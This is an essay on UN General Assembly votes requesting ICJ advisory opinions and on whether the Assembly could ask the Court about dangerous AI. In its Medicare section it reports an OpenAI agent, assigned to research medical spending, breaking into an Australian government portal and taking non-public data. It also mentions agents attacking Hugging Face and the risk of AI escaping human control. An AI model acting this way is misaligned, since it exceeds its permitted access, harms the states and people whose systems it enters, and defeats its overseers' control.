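In 1994 France first tried to block the request with a no-action motion. Under rule 74 of the Assembly's procedure, a member may move to adjourn the debate on an item. Two speakers support the motion, two oppose it, and members vote on it immediately. If it passes, they never vote on the text itself. France argued that the Court was already considering the WHO's request and that a second one would put pressure on the judges just before the 1995 conference on extending the NPT. Hungary called the text "a political step in legal guise". Malaysia replied that the WHO had asked only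 about using nuclear weapons in war, while the Assembly would also ask about threatening to use them, and that disarmament was the Assembly's business under the Charter.

The motion failed by 58 votes to 68, with 26 abstentions. France then proposed deleting "urgently", and Indonesia used the same rule to move that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Indonesia's motion passed by 61 votes to 56. If three of its supporters had voted against it, the Assembly would have had to vote on the deletion. Sweden, which abstained on the request itself, supported Indonesia's motion because it wanted a quick answer if the Assembly was going to ask the Court at all.

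Thirteen of the 58 states that supported the French no-action motion, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Norway, then abstained on the resolution. The motion let them try to stop the request without voting against a question about the law.

The voting list also offers some evidence of pressure on governments, which is otherwise known mainly from campaigners and sponsoring governments. Eight African and Asian members of the Non-Aligned Movement, all once under French rule, voted against the movement's own text: Benin, Cambodia, Comoros, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Gabon, Mauritania and Senegal. No African state without a French colonial past voted against it. This does not prove that France threatened the eight, since governments with close ties to France may have agreed with it, and Algeria, Burkina Faso, Congo and Mali, also former French territories, voted in favour.

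Opponents can also use the weeks between a committee's vote and the Assembly's to try to change states' votes. The Maldives supported the nuclear text in the First Committee but abstained in the final vote. It still called any use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity, but said it was waiting because the WHO's request was pending. In 2022 the text on Israel's occupation passed in committee by 98 votes to 17, with 52 abstentions. By the final vote seven weeks later, it had lost 11 supporters and gained nine opponents. According to press reports, Benjamin Netanyahu telephoned President Zelensky before that vote. Ukraine had voted yes in committee but did not take part in the final vote.

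The United Kingdom asked the sponsors of the Chagos request to withdraw the text so that talks with Mauritius could continue. It told the Assembly that it had held three rounds of talks with Mauritius since September 2016 and had proposed joint management of all the islands except Diego Garcia. France agreed that negotiation was not exhausted. But the African Group had already delayed the text once to allow such talks, which made the British offer less persuasive.

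A government that expects to lose the vote on a request can still try to influence the proceedings. In 2008 Britain and the United States both said that the Court should hear Kosovo on equal terms with Serbia. Serbia wanted no such instruction in the resolution, and none was included, but the Court still invited those who had issued the declaration of independence to contribute.

### What an abstention is worth

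In June 2017 some states planned to abstain on the Chagos request because they considered the dispute bilateral. The British ambassador asked them to vote against it "precisely for that reason". Few did. Of the United Kingdom's 27 EU partners, four also voted against, 22 abstained and Cyprus voted in favour.

Germany abstained on the Chagos request, as it had on the requests about the wall and Kosovo. Talmon (2017), in *Abstention from vote on Chagos Archipelago advisory opinion*, criticises the abstention as more political than legal. Germany had told the Court in an earlier case that consent "lies at the heart of international dispute settlement", and he thinks its abstention helped to open a way round that principle. He warns that Poland or Greece could one day ask the Assembly to request an opinion on German reparations for the Second World War.

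Talmon is right that Germany's votes were hard to reconcile with its legal position, but the vote counts limit the force of his complaint. If every abstainer had voted against, the requests on nuclear weapons and Kosovo would each have failed by three votes. The other four would still have passed, including the one on Chagos, so Germany's abstention there made no difference. Its abstention on Kosovo mattered only in combination with more than 70 others. Germany voted against the December 2022 request on Israel's occupation, which still passed.

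Many states that abstained doubted the procedure but did not object to the likely answer. Dawn's *UN seeks ICJ ruling on Israeli wall* (2003) reported that almost every delegation, including the American one, spoke against the barrier, although 74 states abstained. Sweden told the Court in June 1994, during the WHO's case, that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful, but it abstained that December because it thought a second request would delay the Court's answer.

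### Whether a thin majority weakens the opinion

After the General Assembly voted to request an opinion on the wall, Israel's ambassador pointed out that more than half of the Assembly had not voted for the resolution, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly votes to ask ICJ for opinion* (2003). That group included 101 of the 191 members, but only eight of them had voted against the resolution, and many of the rest disliked the wall. His argument also has no legal effect, because the Court does not consider how members voted on a request, as it said in paragraph 16 of its 1996 opinion.

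Governments have mostly given more support to the resolutions that followed the Court's opinions than to the thinly supported requests for those opinions. Votes in favour rose from 78 to 115 on nuclear weapons, from 90 to 150 on the wall, from 94 to 116 on Chagos, and from 87 to 124 on the occupation. A state that abstained because it did not want the question in court has less reason to abstain once the Court has answered, and voting against the follow-up resolution can look like rejecting the Court. Sponsors also adjust the follow-up text to win more votes. In 2004 Jordan introduced the resolution on the wall for the Arab Group, and Liechtenstein introduced amendments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Emergency Session Overwhelmingly Demands Israel’s Compliance with International Court* (2004). The EU's members, which had abstained on the request, voted in favour.

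In 1998, as in 2002 when the gap was wide, more states supported the duty to negotiate disarmament than supported the whole follow-up resolution. In the First Committee in 1998, 133 states voted for the paragraph on the duty and 100 for the whole resolution, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *UN Committee Passes Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*.

Wide support for a request does not guarantee equally wide support for the opinion. No government asked for a vote on the climate request in 2023. In July 2025 the Court advised unanimously that states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in good faith to do so. When the Assembly endorsed the opinion in May 2026, eight states voted against it, including the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, according to the United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*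 (2024).

A divided vote matters more when states disagree about the law itself. They did over nuclear weapons, and the same disagreement had already kept the General Assembly's earlier declarations from proving a ban under customary law. Over Chagos, most of the states that explained their abstentions wanted Britain and Mauritius to settle the dispute themselves.

There is little sign that the size of the vote affects whether the state concerned complies. The request with the most recorded votes, in 2024, produced an opinion that Israel rejected, while the United Kingdom eventually signed a treaty after a request that received 94 votes. The United Kingdom's isolation may have mattered more than the size of that vote, since only five other states voted with it on the follow-up resolution in 2019. But seven cases are too few to separate the effect of the votes from other differences between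 the cases.

Support can also fade after the opinion, when sponsors need governments to act on it. In January 2025 nine states founded the Hague Group to coordinate legal and diplomatic measures over Palestine, including carrying out the 2024 opinion and blocking arms transfers to Israel. Colombia co-chaired the group, but after a change of government it withdrew its intervention in South Africa's lawsuit against Israel in September 2026 and left the group in October. *The Hague Group and the Uneven Volatility of Intervention Coalitions* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that coalitions built for a single legal cause are fragile because governments change. The older Non-Aligned Movement has 120 members, but it works by consensus and never organised itself around South Africa's lawsuit. A request for an opinion is less exposed to elections than an intervention, because its supporters only have to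 stay together for one vote.

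## Could the General Assembly ask about dangerous AI?

Every successful request had a government or a campaign pushing for it from the start. No government or campaign appears to have publicly proposed asking the International Court of Justice about dangerous AI, though law journals may contain suggestions that never reached the news.

The closest proposal is *Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 article in a postgraduate journal at the University of Aberdeen. It argues that the Court should rule on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, in a lawsuit or an advisory opinion. The author wants the Court to act before such weapons fully replace human soldiers. But the Court cannot take up a subject on its own, so a state would first have to sue or win a vote to request an opinion.

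*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is closer in substance. It argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's catastrophic risks and cooperate against them, even without conclusive evidence of how likely those risks are. It expects that a tribunal with jurisdiction to test that duty will be hard to find, and turns to human rights bodies, which already hear complaints. A request from the General Assembly would solve the jurisdiction problem, because no state has to agree to be a defendant.

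The campaigners who know how to organise a request have other priorities. In July 2026 a conference in The Hague marked 30 years since the nuclear weapons opinion, and the new request on its agenda concerned the Security Council veto, according to PNND's *The Relevance of ICJ Advisory Opinions* (2026). A webinar on the anniversary itself covered AI in nuclear command systems as a legal problem, but not as a question for the Court, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *Emerging Risks, Emerging legal frameworks* (2026). LAW not War, a campaign described in WFM-IGP's *Legal Alternatives to War*, encourages UN bodies to seek more opinions but does not mention AI. Groups worried about AI tend to want a treaty instead. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, for example, calls for a negotiated international ban on superintelligent AI.

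### What the votes on AI show

In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems, without a vote. The United States had drafted it, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution* (2024) records. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries to build AI capacity, also without a vote. Both texts set out principles and created no binding rules. Votes on more specific texts have divided governments in several different ways:

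| Subject | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI (79/239) | General Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
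| Members of the UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russia's text on AI governance | Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have the steadiest support. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. The main change since then is in the position of the United States, which, like Russia, opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI (80/58). The US delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

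Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command had much less support. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the systems governments use to command their nuclear weapons. UN Press lists nine states that voted against it, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained.

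The Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Shorouk News (2026) reported that the American representative called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the meeting that existing institutions "are not ready for machines that command", according to de Silva de Alwis (2026), in *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches*.

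Russia's November 2026 text divided the UN differently again. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and excludes military uses. Brazil, India and China supported it, and the United States and the European Union opposed it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the 47 abstentions shown above, while Kommersant (2026) gives 42. Most of the 57 states that voted against the text had supported the panel nine months earlier, so their votes do not measure opposition to a UN role in AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural.

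Governments that voted for these resolutions may still not want the Court involved. In October 2003 the Assembly demanded by 144 votes to 4 that Israel stop building its wall. Seven weeks later, only 90 states voted to ask the Court about the wall, a loss of more than a third. If the resolution on nuclear command lost support at the same rate, a request on that subject would get about 74 votes. That would be enough even if every state that abstained or voted against the resolution in 2025 voted against the request. A request with the same initial support as autonomous weapons would get about 100 votes. One case is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that a request on AI could pass with a majority similar to the one that sent the question of nuclear weapons to the Court.

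### Possible sponsors

Mexico is the most obvious candidate, at least for a question about nuclear command. It wrote the existing resolution and has long worked for nuclear disarmament. It also voted for Russia's text in 2026 while asking others to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue, so it can talk to both sides of that dispute.

Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons, and 30 other states co-sponsored its 2025 text, according to Stop Killer Robots. Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Trinidad and Tobago have hosted regional conferences on the subject. The Philippines and Sierra Leone also co-sponsored the May 2026 resolution on the climate opinion, according to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors, so they have backed both limits on military technology and an advisory opinion. Vanuatu took the climate request through the Assembly and has more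 experience of the process than any other government.

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the resolutions on military AI and co-sponsored the climate text. They are less likely to lead a request, because both depend on the United States for their defence and the Netherlands is also overseeing the talks on autonomous weapons. Their abstention would help the sponsors more than hurt them, since abstentions do not count as votes.

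### Interests against a request

The United States would lead the opposition. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representative rejected global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews (2026). President Trump told the UN that his country was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there. The United States has voted against every General Assembly request for an advisory opinion put to a recorded vote since 1994.

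Russia wants the UN to lead on civilian AI but not to limit military AI. Its ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for further restrictions, according to 72news (2026). Russia would probably vote against a question about weapons or launch decisions, and against a general question that covered military systems.

China is harder to predict. At the same Security Council meeting, it called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological lead through monopoly. A question about states' duties would fit that argument, but those duties would also apply to China, which has its own advanced AI companies. China abstained in the vote on nuclear command and took no part in the nuclear weapons proceedings of the 1990s, so another abstention seems most likely.

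Developing states that want more access to AI hold the votes that matter most. Many of them supported Russia's text, whose sponsors promised wider access and warned against letting a few companies and countries monopolise the technology. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. These governments may suspect that others would use a duty to prevent harm as an excuse to withhold technology from them.

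Poor and vulnerable states had reason to seek an opinion on climate change, because other countries' emissions were harming them and they had contributed little. Many of the same states hope to benefit from AI and have not yet suffered much visible harm from it. A sponsor could therefore ask about duties to help developing countries as well as duties to prevent harm. That would lose some Western support, since Western governments resisted the passages on sharing technology in Russia's text, according to Russia's deputy ambassador.

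### Three possible questions

A question modelled on the nuclear weapons request would ask about permission:

> Is the development or use of artificial intelligence systems capable of causing mass harm in any circumstance permitted under international law?

The climate request asked what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. A question modelled on it would ask about obligations:

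> What obligations do states have under international law to prevent artificial intelligence systems under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states and their peoples, and to cooperate for that purpose, including by assisting developing countries?

A narrower question would cover launch decisions:

> What obligations do states that possess nuclear weapons have to keep decisions to use them under human control, if their command, control and communications systems include artificial intelligence?

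The word "if" in the launch question matters because the Court refused to let the Assembly settle a disputed fact through the wording of its Kosovo question. The obligations question leaves out the word "dangerous" for the same reason. It also has no equivalent to the second half of the climate request, which asked about the legal consequences for states that cause significant harm. Adding one would invite the Court to set out duties to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation, but it would also alarm governments with large AI industries.

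None of the three questions names a state or arises from a dispute between two states, so the objection about lack of consent that Israel and the United Kingdom made would hardly apply. Opponents would have to rely instead on the kinds of objection that the nuclear-armed states raised in 1995.

**The objection that a question is too abstract** would not stop any of the three questions, because the Court rejected it in 1996. But the permission question would still be hard to answer, because the judges would have to decide which systems it covers. In September 2026, after years of talks, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Systems "capable of causing mass harm" would be much harder to define, since the same model may help one user design a drug and another design a poison.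 The obligations question avoids most of this problem because it concerns what states must do about significant harm, whatever kind of system causes it.

The United States would probably object that the question is too political, repeating that AI governance is not the UN's business. This is a weak legal argument, because the Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI since 2024, starting with one proposed by the United States. The launch question is the safest from this objection, because it falls within disarmament.

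Governments can now object that a request might disturb several sets of talks, including the Global Dialogue, the negotiations on autonomous weapons and a new UN forum on military AI, which Vestner and Cleobury note in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Court has always declined to guess at such effects, so the objection would matter more in the Assembly than in The Hague. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia's text tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, and European governments could say the same about a request. That argument would be harder to make about autonomous weapons if, as 72news reports, governments have postponed the UN talks on regulating them until 2028, though no other outlet seems to have confirmed this. Sponsors could also cite JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), which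 reports that even arms manufacturers have asked for more clarity about the law.

**Disputed facts** are the strongest objection to a request about AI. The Court's answers to the other three objections do not depend on the subject, so they would work for AI as they did for nuclear weapons. On facts, the judges have asked since the Western Sahara case whether they have enough information to reach a judicial conclusion, which varies with the subject.

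In *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the states before it accepted as the best available science. AI has no equally accepted source yet. Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced systems are to escape human control, and companies hold much of the evidence. The UN's scientific panel on AI could eventually fill this gap, but its members took up their three-year terms only in 2026, and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, voted against approving them. The evidence would also go out of date quickly. The Court took 19 months to answer the nuclear weapons request and 28 months to answer the one on climate change, and AI systems may change a great deal in that time.

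A lack of facts would cause the most difficulty for the permission question, because the judges could not rule out every circumstance without knowing what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them. The Court had a similar problem with small nuclear weapons in 1996. The launch question involves some of the most secret facts that governments hold, but the judges would not need to know how any system works to say whether a human must decide. Four nuclear powers have also narrowed the factual dispute. The United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and President Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024. The obligations question needs more facts than the launch question, but the Court could describe the care that states must take without predicting which system will fail.

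Even the objection about facts would probably not lead the Court to refuse to answer. The bigger risk for sponsors is an answer as incomplete as the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

### How likely a request is

The General Assembly could plausibly request an opinion on dangerous AI, but it is unlikely to do so in the next few years. The legal obstacles are small. The launch question probably has enough votes, and the obligations question could too if developing states think they would gain from it. But there is no sponsor or campaign yet, and both take time to build. The World Court Project took about two and a half years to get its request through the Assembly, and the Pacific students took about four. If a campaign on AI began in 2027 and moved at the same speed, the Assembly would vote between 2029 and 2031, and the Court would answer one and a half to two and a half years later.

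There is, at a rough estimate, a one in ten chance that the Assembly will request an opinion on any of these questions by the end of 2030. The chance would rise sharply if an AI system caused serious harm across a border, because a government would then have a grievance like the one that drove Mauritius. It would fall if the major powers began negotiating a treaty, since many governments would prefer to wait for the result.

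The launch question would be the easiest to start with, because Mexico's resolution supplies most of the wording and the groups that campaigned for the 1996 opinion already study the subject. But it covers only a small part of the danger from AI, and governments mostly say that they already keep humans in charge of launch decisions. The obligations question would cover much more, including systems that private companies build, and is the better choice for a sponsor with several years to win over developing states. The permission question is a poor choice because it would attract the most opposition and depend the most on disputed facts. The judges could also easily answer it as they answered the nuclear one, with a general statement and an undefined exception.

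## What the Court could say about dangerous AI, and what that would change

If the General Assembly asked about dangerous AI, the judges would begin by choosing the most directly relevant law, as they did with nuclear weapons and climate change. On climate change they could start from three treaties that states had negotiated for the purpose (the UN framework convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015), but AI has no equivalent. The first binding treaty on the risks of AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, does not specifically address threats to human survival and lets governments exempt their national security work. The Court would have to rely mostly on general rules that states and judges developed to deal with factory smoke, minefields, police shootings and war.

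### The rules the judges could use

The duty to prevent harm began with a complaint by the United States that fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, were drifting into Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may permit this if the injury is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". The International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

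In the climate proceedings, some governments argued that the duty covers only direct damage across a border. In its opinion to the UN General Assembly, the Court disagreed and applied the duty to the whole climate system. But this was still a duty to protect the environment. A disabled hospital network or a stolen database is not environmental harm, so the judges would have to extend the duty further to cover such harm from AI. They could cite the wording of the Corfu Channel judgment, which is not limited to the environment.

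The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, offers partial support. Its 2001 articles on prevention cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which is how many experts describe the danger from advanced AI. But the articles apply only to harm with physical consequences, so they would cover an engineered disease but probably not a purely digital attack.

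A state meets the duty through due diligence, which includes making suitable rules, enforcing them, assessing risks and warning other states. What a state must do depends partly on its capacity to influence events, so the countries where the leading AI companies are based would have to do the most. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because science had "indisputably established" the risk, but it could not say that science has established the risk of AI systems escaping human control as firmly.

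States also have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. The Court linked it to prevention because "unco-ordinated individual efforts" may achieve little. That reasoning fits AI well, since a developer held back in one country can be overtaken by a rival in another. The evidence for a duty to cooperate on AI would be weaker, however. The Court relied on environmental declarations and practice, whereas for AI it would have the UN Charter's general commitment to cooperation and a few years of General Assembly resolutions. The duties to give poorer countries money and technology for climate action came mainly from the Paris Agreement, so a sponsor that also asks about assistance to win developing states' votes may get little guidance on that point.

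In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem examines the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. She uses the test in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that test, a state breaches the duty if it infringes another state's territorial integrity, or interferes with or usurps its inherently governmental functions. In her example, a government uses an AI model for its own defence, and the model, without its operators' knowledge, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Whether this is a breach may depend on whether the duty requires intent. She assumes that the duty exists, which is disputed. The duty also governs only what states do, so it would cover an intelligence agency's AI system but not a company's.

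International humanitarian law covers AI weapons, because the Court held in 1996 that it extends to weapons not yet invented. It has little bearing on building a system in peacetime, or on a system that escapes from its developer. The weapons treaties apply more clearly to deliberate misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires its parties to prevent anyone on their territory from developing such weapons. A government that knowingly let a company sell an AI system that helped customers make a pathogen would arguably breach the convention, and the Court could say so without a new rule.

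### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think states must already regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* has four steps:

- Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally accept that the risk is above zero.
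- Under the precautionary principle, set out in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.
- The principle has spread from environmental law to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it is now a general principle of international law.
- The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create or that no human controls. Read with the precautionary principle, it obliges states to assess the danger from AI, pass laws, supervise developers and punish violations before anyone has proof.

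The last step avoids the problem that human rights law does not bind companies directly, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them.

The claim that precaution is a general principle is the weakest step. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites much of the evidence against it in its footnotes. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeal body said in 1998 that, outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. In July 2025 the Court's climate opinion treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. If the principle creates no separate duty even for the climate, it is hard to see how it could create one for AI.

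Precaution can still affect how a state carries out a duty it already has, so the argument depends on the right to life and how likely a threat must be before a state has to act. In a 1998 case about a threatened family, the European Court of Human Rights required "a real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, uses a looser test of "reasonably foreseeable threats".

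Druzin, Boute and Ramsden prefer the looser test and cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered the effects of rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The three also cite European cases, including ones about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, where the danger was of a familiar kind, but they place AI among the risks whose very existence scientists dispute.

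Their evidence of the danger includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows serious concern, but judges would find it weak evidence of what is foreseeable. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. EJIL: Talk! lists several, including the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that develops AI tools. After these incidents, a government can hardly claim that it could not foresee an agent breaking into a computer system without instructions. Experts still disagree about the risk of extinction, although a court may accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

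Whether human rights duties extend to people abroad is also unsettled. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people outside its territory if the activity that caused it took place under the state's authority. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of harm that companies cause abroad. But in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 countries other than their own, because those countries had no jurisdiction over the six. The United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory, and China has signed but never ratified it.

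This objection matters less for extinction than for smaller harms, because a system that threatened everyone would also threaten people in the state where a company built it. Each government would then owe the duty to its own people. A government has a stronger defence if its companies endanger only foreigners.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden turn to human rights bodies, but those bodies have little reach over the two leading AI states, the United States and China. Neither state accepts the jurisdiction of a human rights court or lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee.

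The paper's conclusion goes further than the present law. A more modest version, that a state must assess the dangers that AI developers under its jurisdiction pose to life and regulate them as the evidence warrants, is defensible. Even if the Court adopted the full argument, it would have to decide what kind of regulation the duty requires, a question the paper leaves to others.

### The Medicare portal

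In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models normally have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On the Medicare portal it obtained public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

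OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised to members of the Australian Parliament, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A task force was to check whether the company had broken Australian law, though government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

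International law would not treat the break-in itself as an act of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that a government agency directed the agent. The United States could be responsible only for its own failure to take care. That depends on several points:

- **Knowledge.** Under Corfu Channel, a state must not *knowingly* let its territory be used against others. Up to 15 September, the published timeline involves only the company and Australian agencies. Australia would have to argue that Washington should have known of the danger, which was harder in June than it would be after the Hugging Face attack became public.
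- **Harm.** The duty to prevent covers significant harm. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.
- **Care.** If the duty applied, the United States would have to show reasonable rules and supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian Parliament that telling governments about such breaches was at their discretion, according to Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California has required large developers to report some serious incidents since January 2026, but its definitions mostly concern death, injury or catastrophic risk.

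On these facts, the United States probably did not breach any duty to Australia in June. At most, it would now have a duty to take reasonable steps to stop its companies' agents from doing the same again. The obvious step would be a rule requiring prompt notice.

Even this modest conclusion assumes that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to make it a general duty. It is also unclear whether copying a government's files violates its rights, because states spy on each other constantly and have never agreed that this is unlawful. The facts are incomplete too, since Australia has not released its full review, and what American officials knew or required of OpenAI has not been established.

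A worse breach, such as an agent stopping Medicare from paying doctors for a week, would change the analysis because it would cause significant harm and disrupt a government service. After the incidents of 2026, the United States could not easily claim that it had no warning.

At best, an advisory opinion would give Australia the test to apply, but it would not decide any of this. In the climate case, the Court said it was "not called upon" to determine any state's responsibility, which would need a close look at the facts of each case.

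### Four possible answers

The wording of a request would affect which of these answers the Court gave:

| Answer | Question most likely to produce it | Who would cite it |
|---|---|---|
| States have specific duties to regulate AI, assess risks and report incidents | What obligations do states have to prevent harm? | Regulators and governments that want a treaty |
| States must act with care, but the Court says little about how | What obligations do states have to prevent harm? | Almost everyone |
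| The Court cannot decide when a state's survival is at stake | Is dangerous AI permitted in any circumstance? | Nuclear-armed states and those that fear falling behind |
| Nothing in international law prohibits building such systems | Is dangerous AI permitted in any circumstance? | States and companies racing to build them |

To give the first answer, the judges would have to extend the duty to prevent harm beyond the environment and say what care it requires of states when the harm comes from AI. They could draw on the European Court of Human Rights, which has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. For AI, this could mean testing the most capable systems before release, supervising their developers and promptly telling other states about breaches.

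The Court would most likely (perhaps a 60% chance) give a general answer to the obligations question. In the climate case, the treaties and the Paris Agreement's temperature goal helped the Court say what the duty of care required. There is no such agreement on AI, so cautious judges might say only that states must use the means reasonably available to them and cooperate in good faith. Every government could claim to be doing so already. The answer would still settle that the duty covers AI, which the United States could dispute today.

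A *non liquet* like the one on extreme self-defence in 1996 would be most dangerous if a government could extend it to an arms race. A government might claim that its survival depends on building advanced AI before a rival does. This is a poor comparison with self-defence, because building a system is not a response to an attack, but a question about "any circumstance" would invite the comparison. The launch question, about keeping nuclear decisions under human control, is closer to the 1996 problem, because a state might argue that only an automated system could respond before incoming missiles destroyed its forces.

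No treaty bans advanced AI, and states are racing to build it. If the Court looked only for a prohibition, as it did over Kosovo, it would probably find none. The judges might add that other rules limit what states may do with such systems, but governments could leave that part out when they cite the opinion, as Russia did with the Kosovo opinion when it annexed Crimea. For campaigners, such an opinion would be worse than none, because states building AI could use it to defend what they are doing.

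The obligations question reduces this risk, because a short list of obligations is harder to present as permission. But a government could still say that the Court had examined the law and found nothing specific to AI.

### Whether the answer would come too late

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the length would grow more than sixfold in the 19 months that the nuclear weapons opinion took, and sixteenfold in the 28 months that the climate opinion took. If it doubles every four months, which fits the more recent data better, it would grow about 27-fold and 128-fold over the same periods. Danger need not grow at the same rate as task length, but these figures suggest that the systems described in governments' written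 statements would be obsolete before the judges voted.

The climate case gives an idea of what can happen in AI while the Court prepares an opinion. The General Assembly requested the opinion in March 2023, the same month an open letter asked AI developers to pause their work for six months, which they did not do. Within a year of the Court's answer, an AI agent had broken into a government portal.

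The Court can move faster. It answered the question about the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission in less than two months and the question about Israel's wall in seven. But the first concerned a single duty to arbitrate, and the second concerned a structure that was easy to document. A request on AI would involve many more governments and much more disputed evidence, so two years is a safer guess.

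Delay would most weaken an opinion that described particular systems or set a technical threshold. A due diligence standard would stay useful for longer, because what it requires depends on current scientific knowledge and the risk involved. Precautions that were adequate in 2027 might fall short in 2030 under the same opinion. Sponsors who expect a slow answer should therefore ask about duties and not mention the capabilities of current systems.

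### What would change afterwards

An opinion could help governments that already want to act:

- **Treaty talks.** A duty to cooperate would let states ask others to justify a refusal to negotiate. In the climate case, the Court said that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. It would not oblige them to sign anything.
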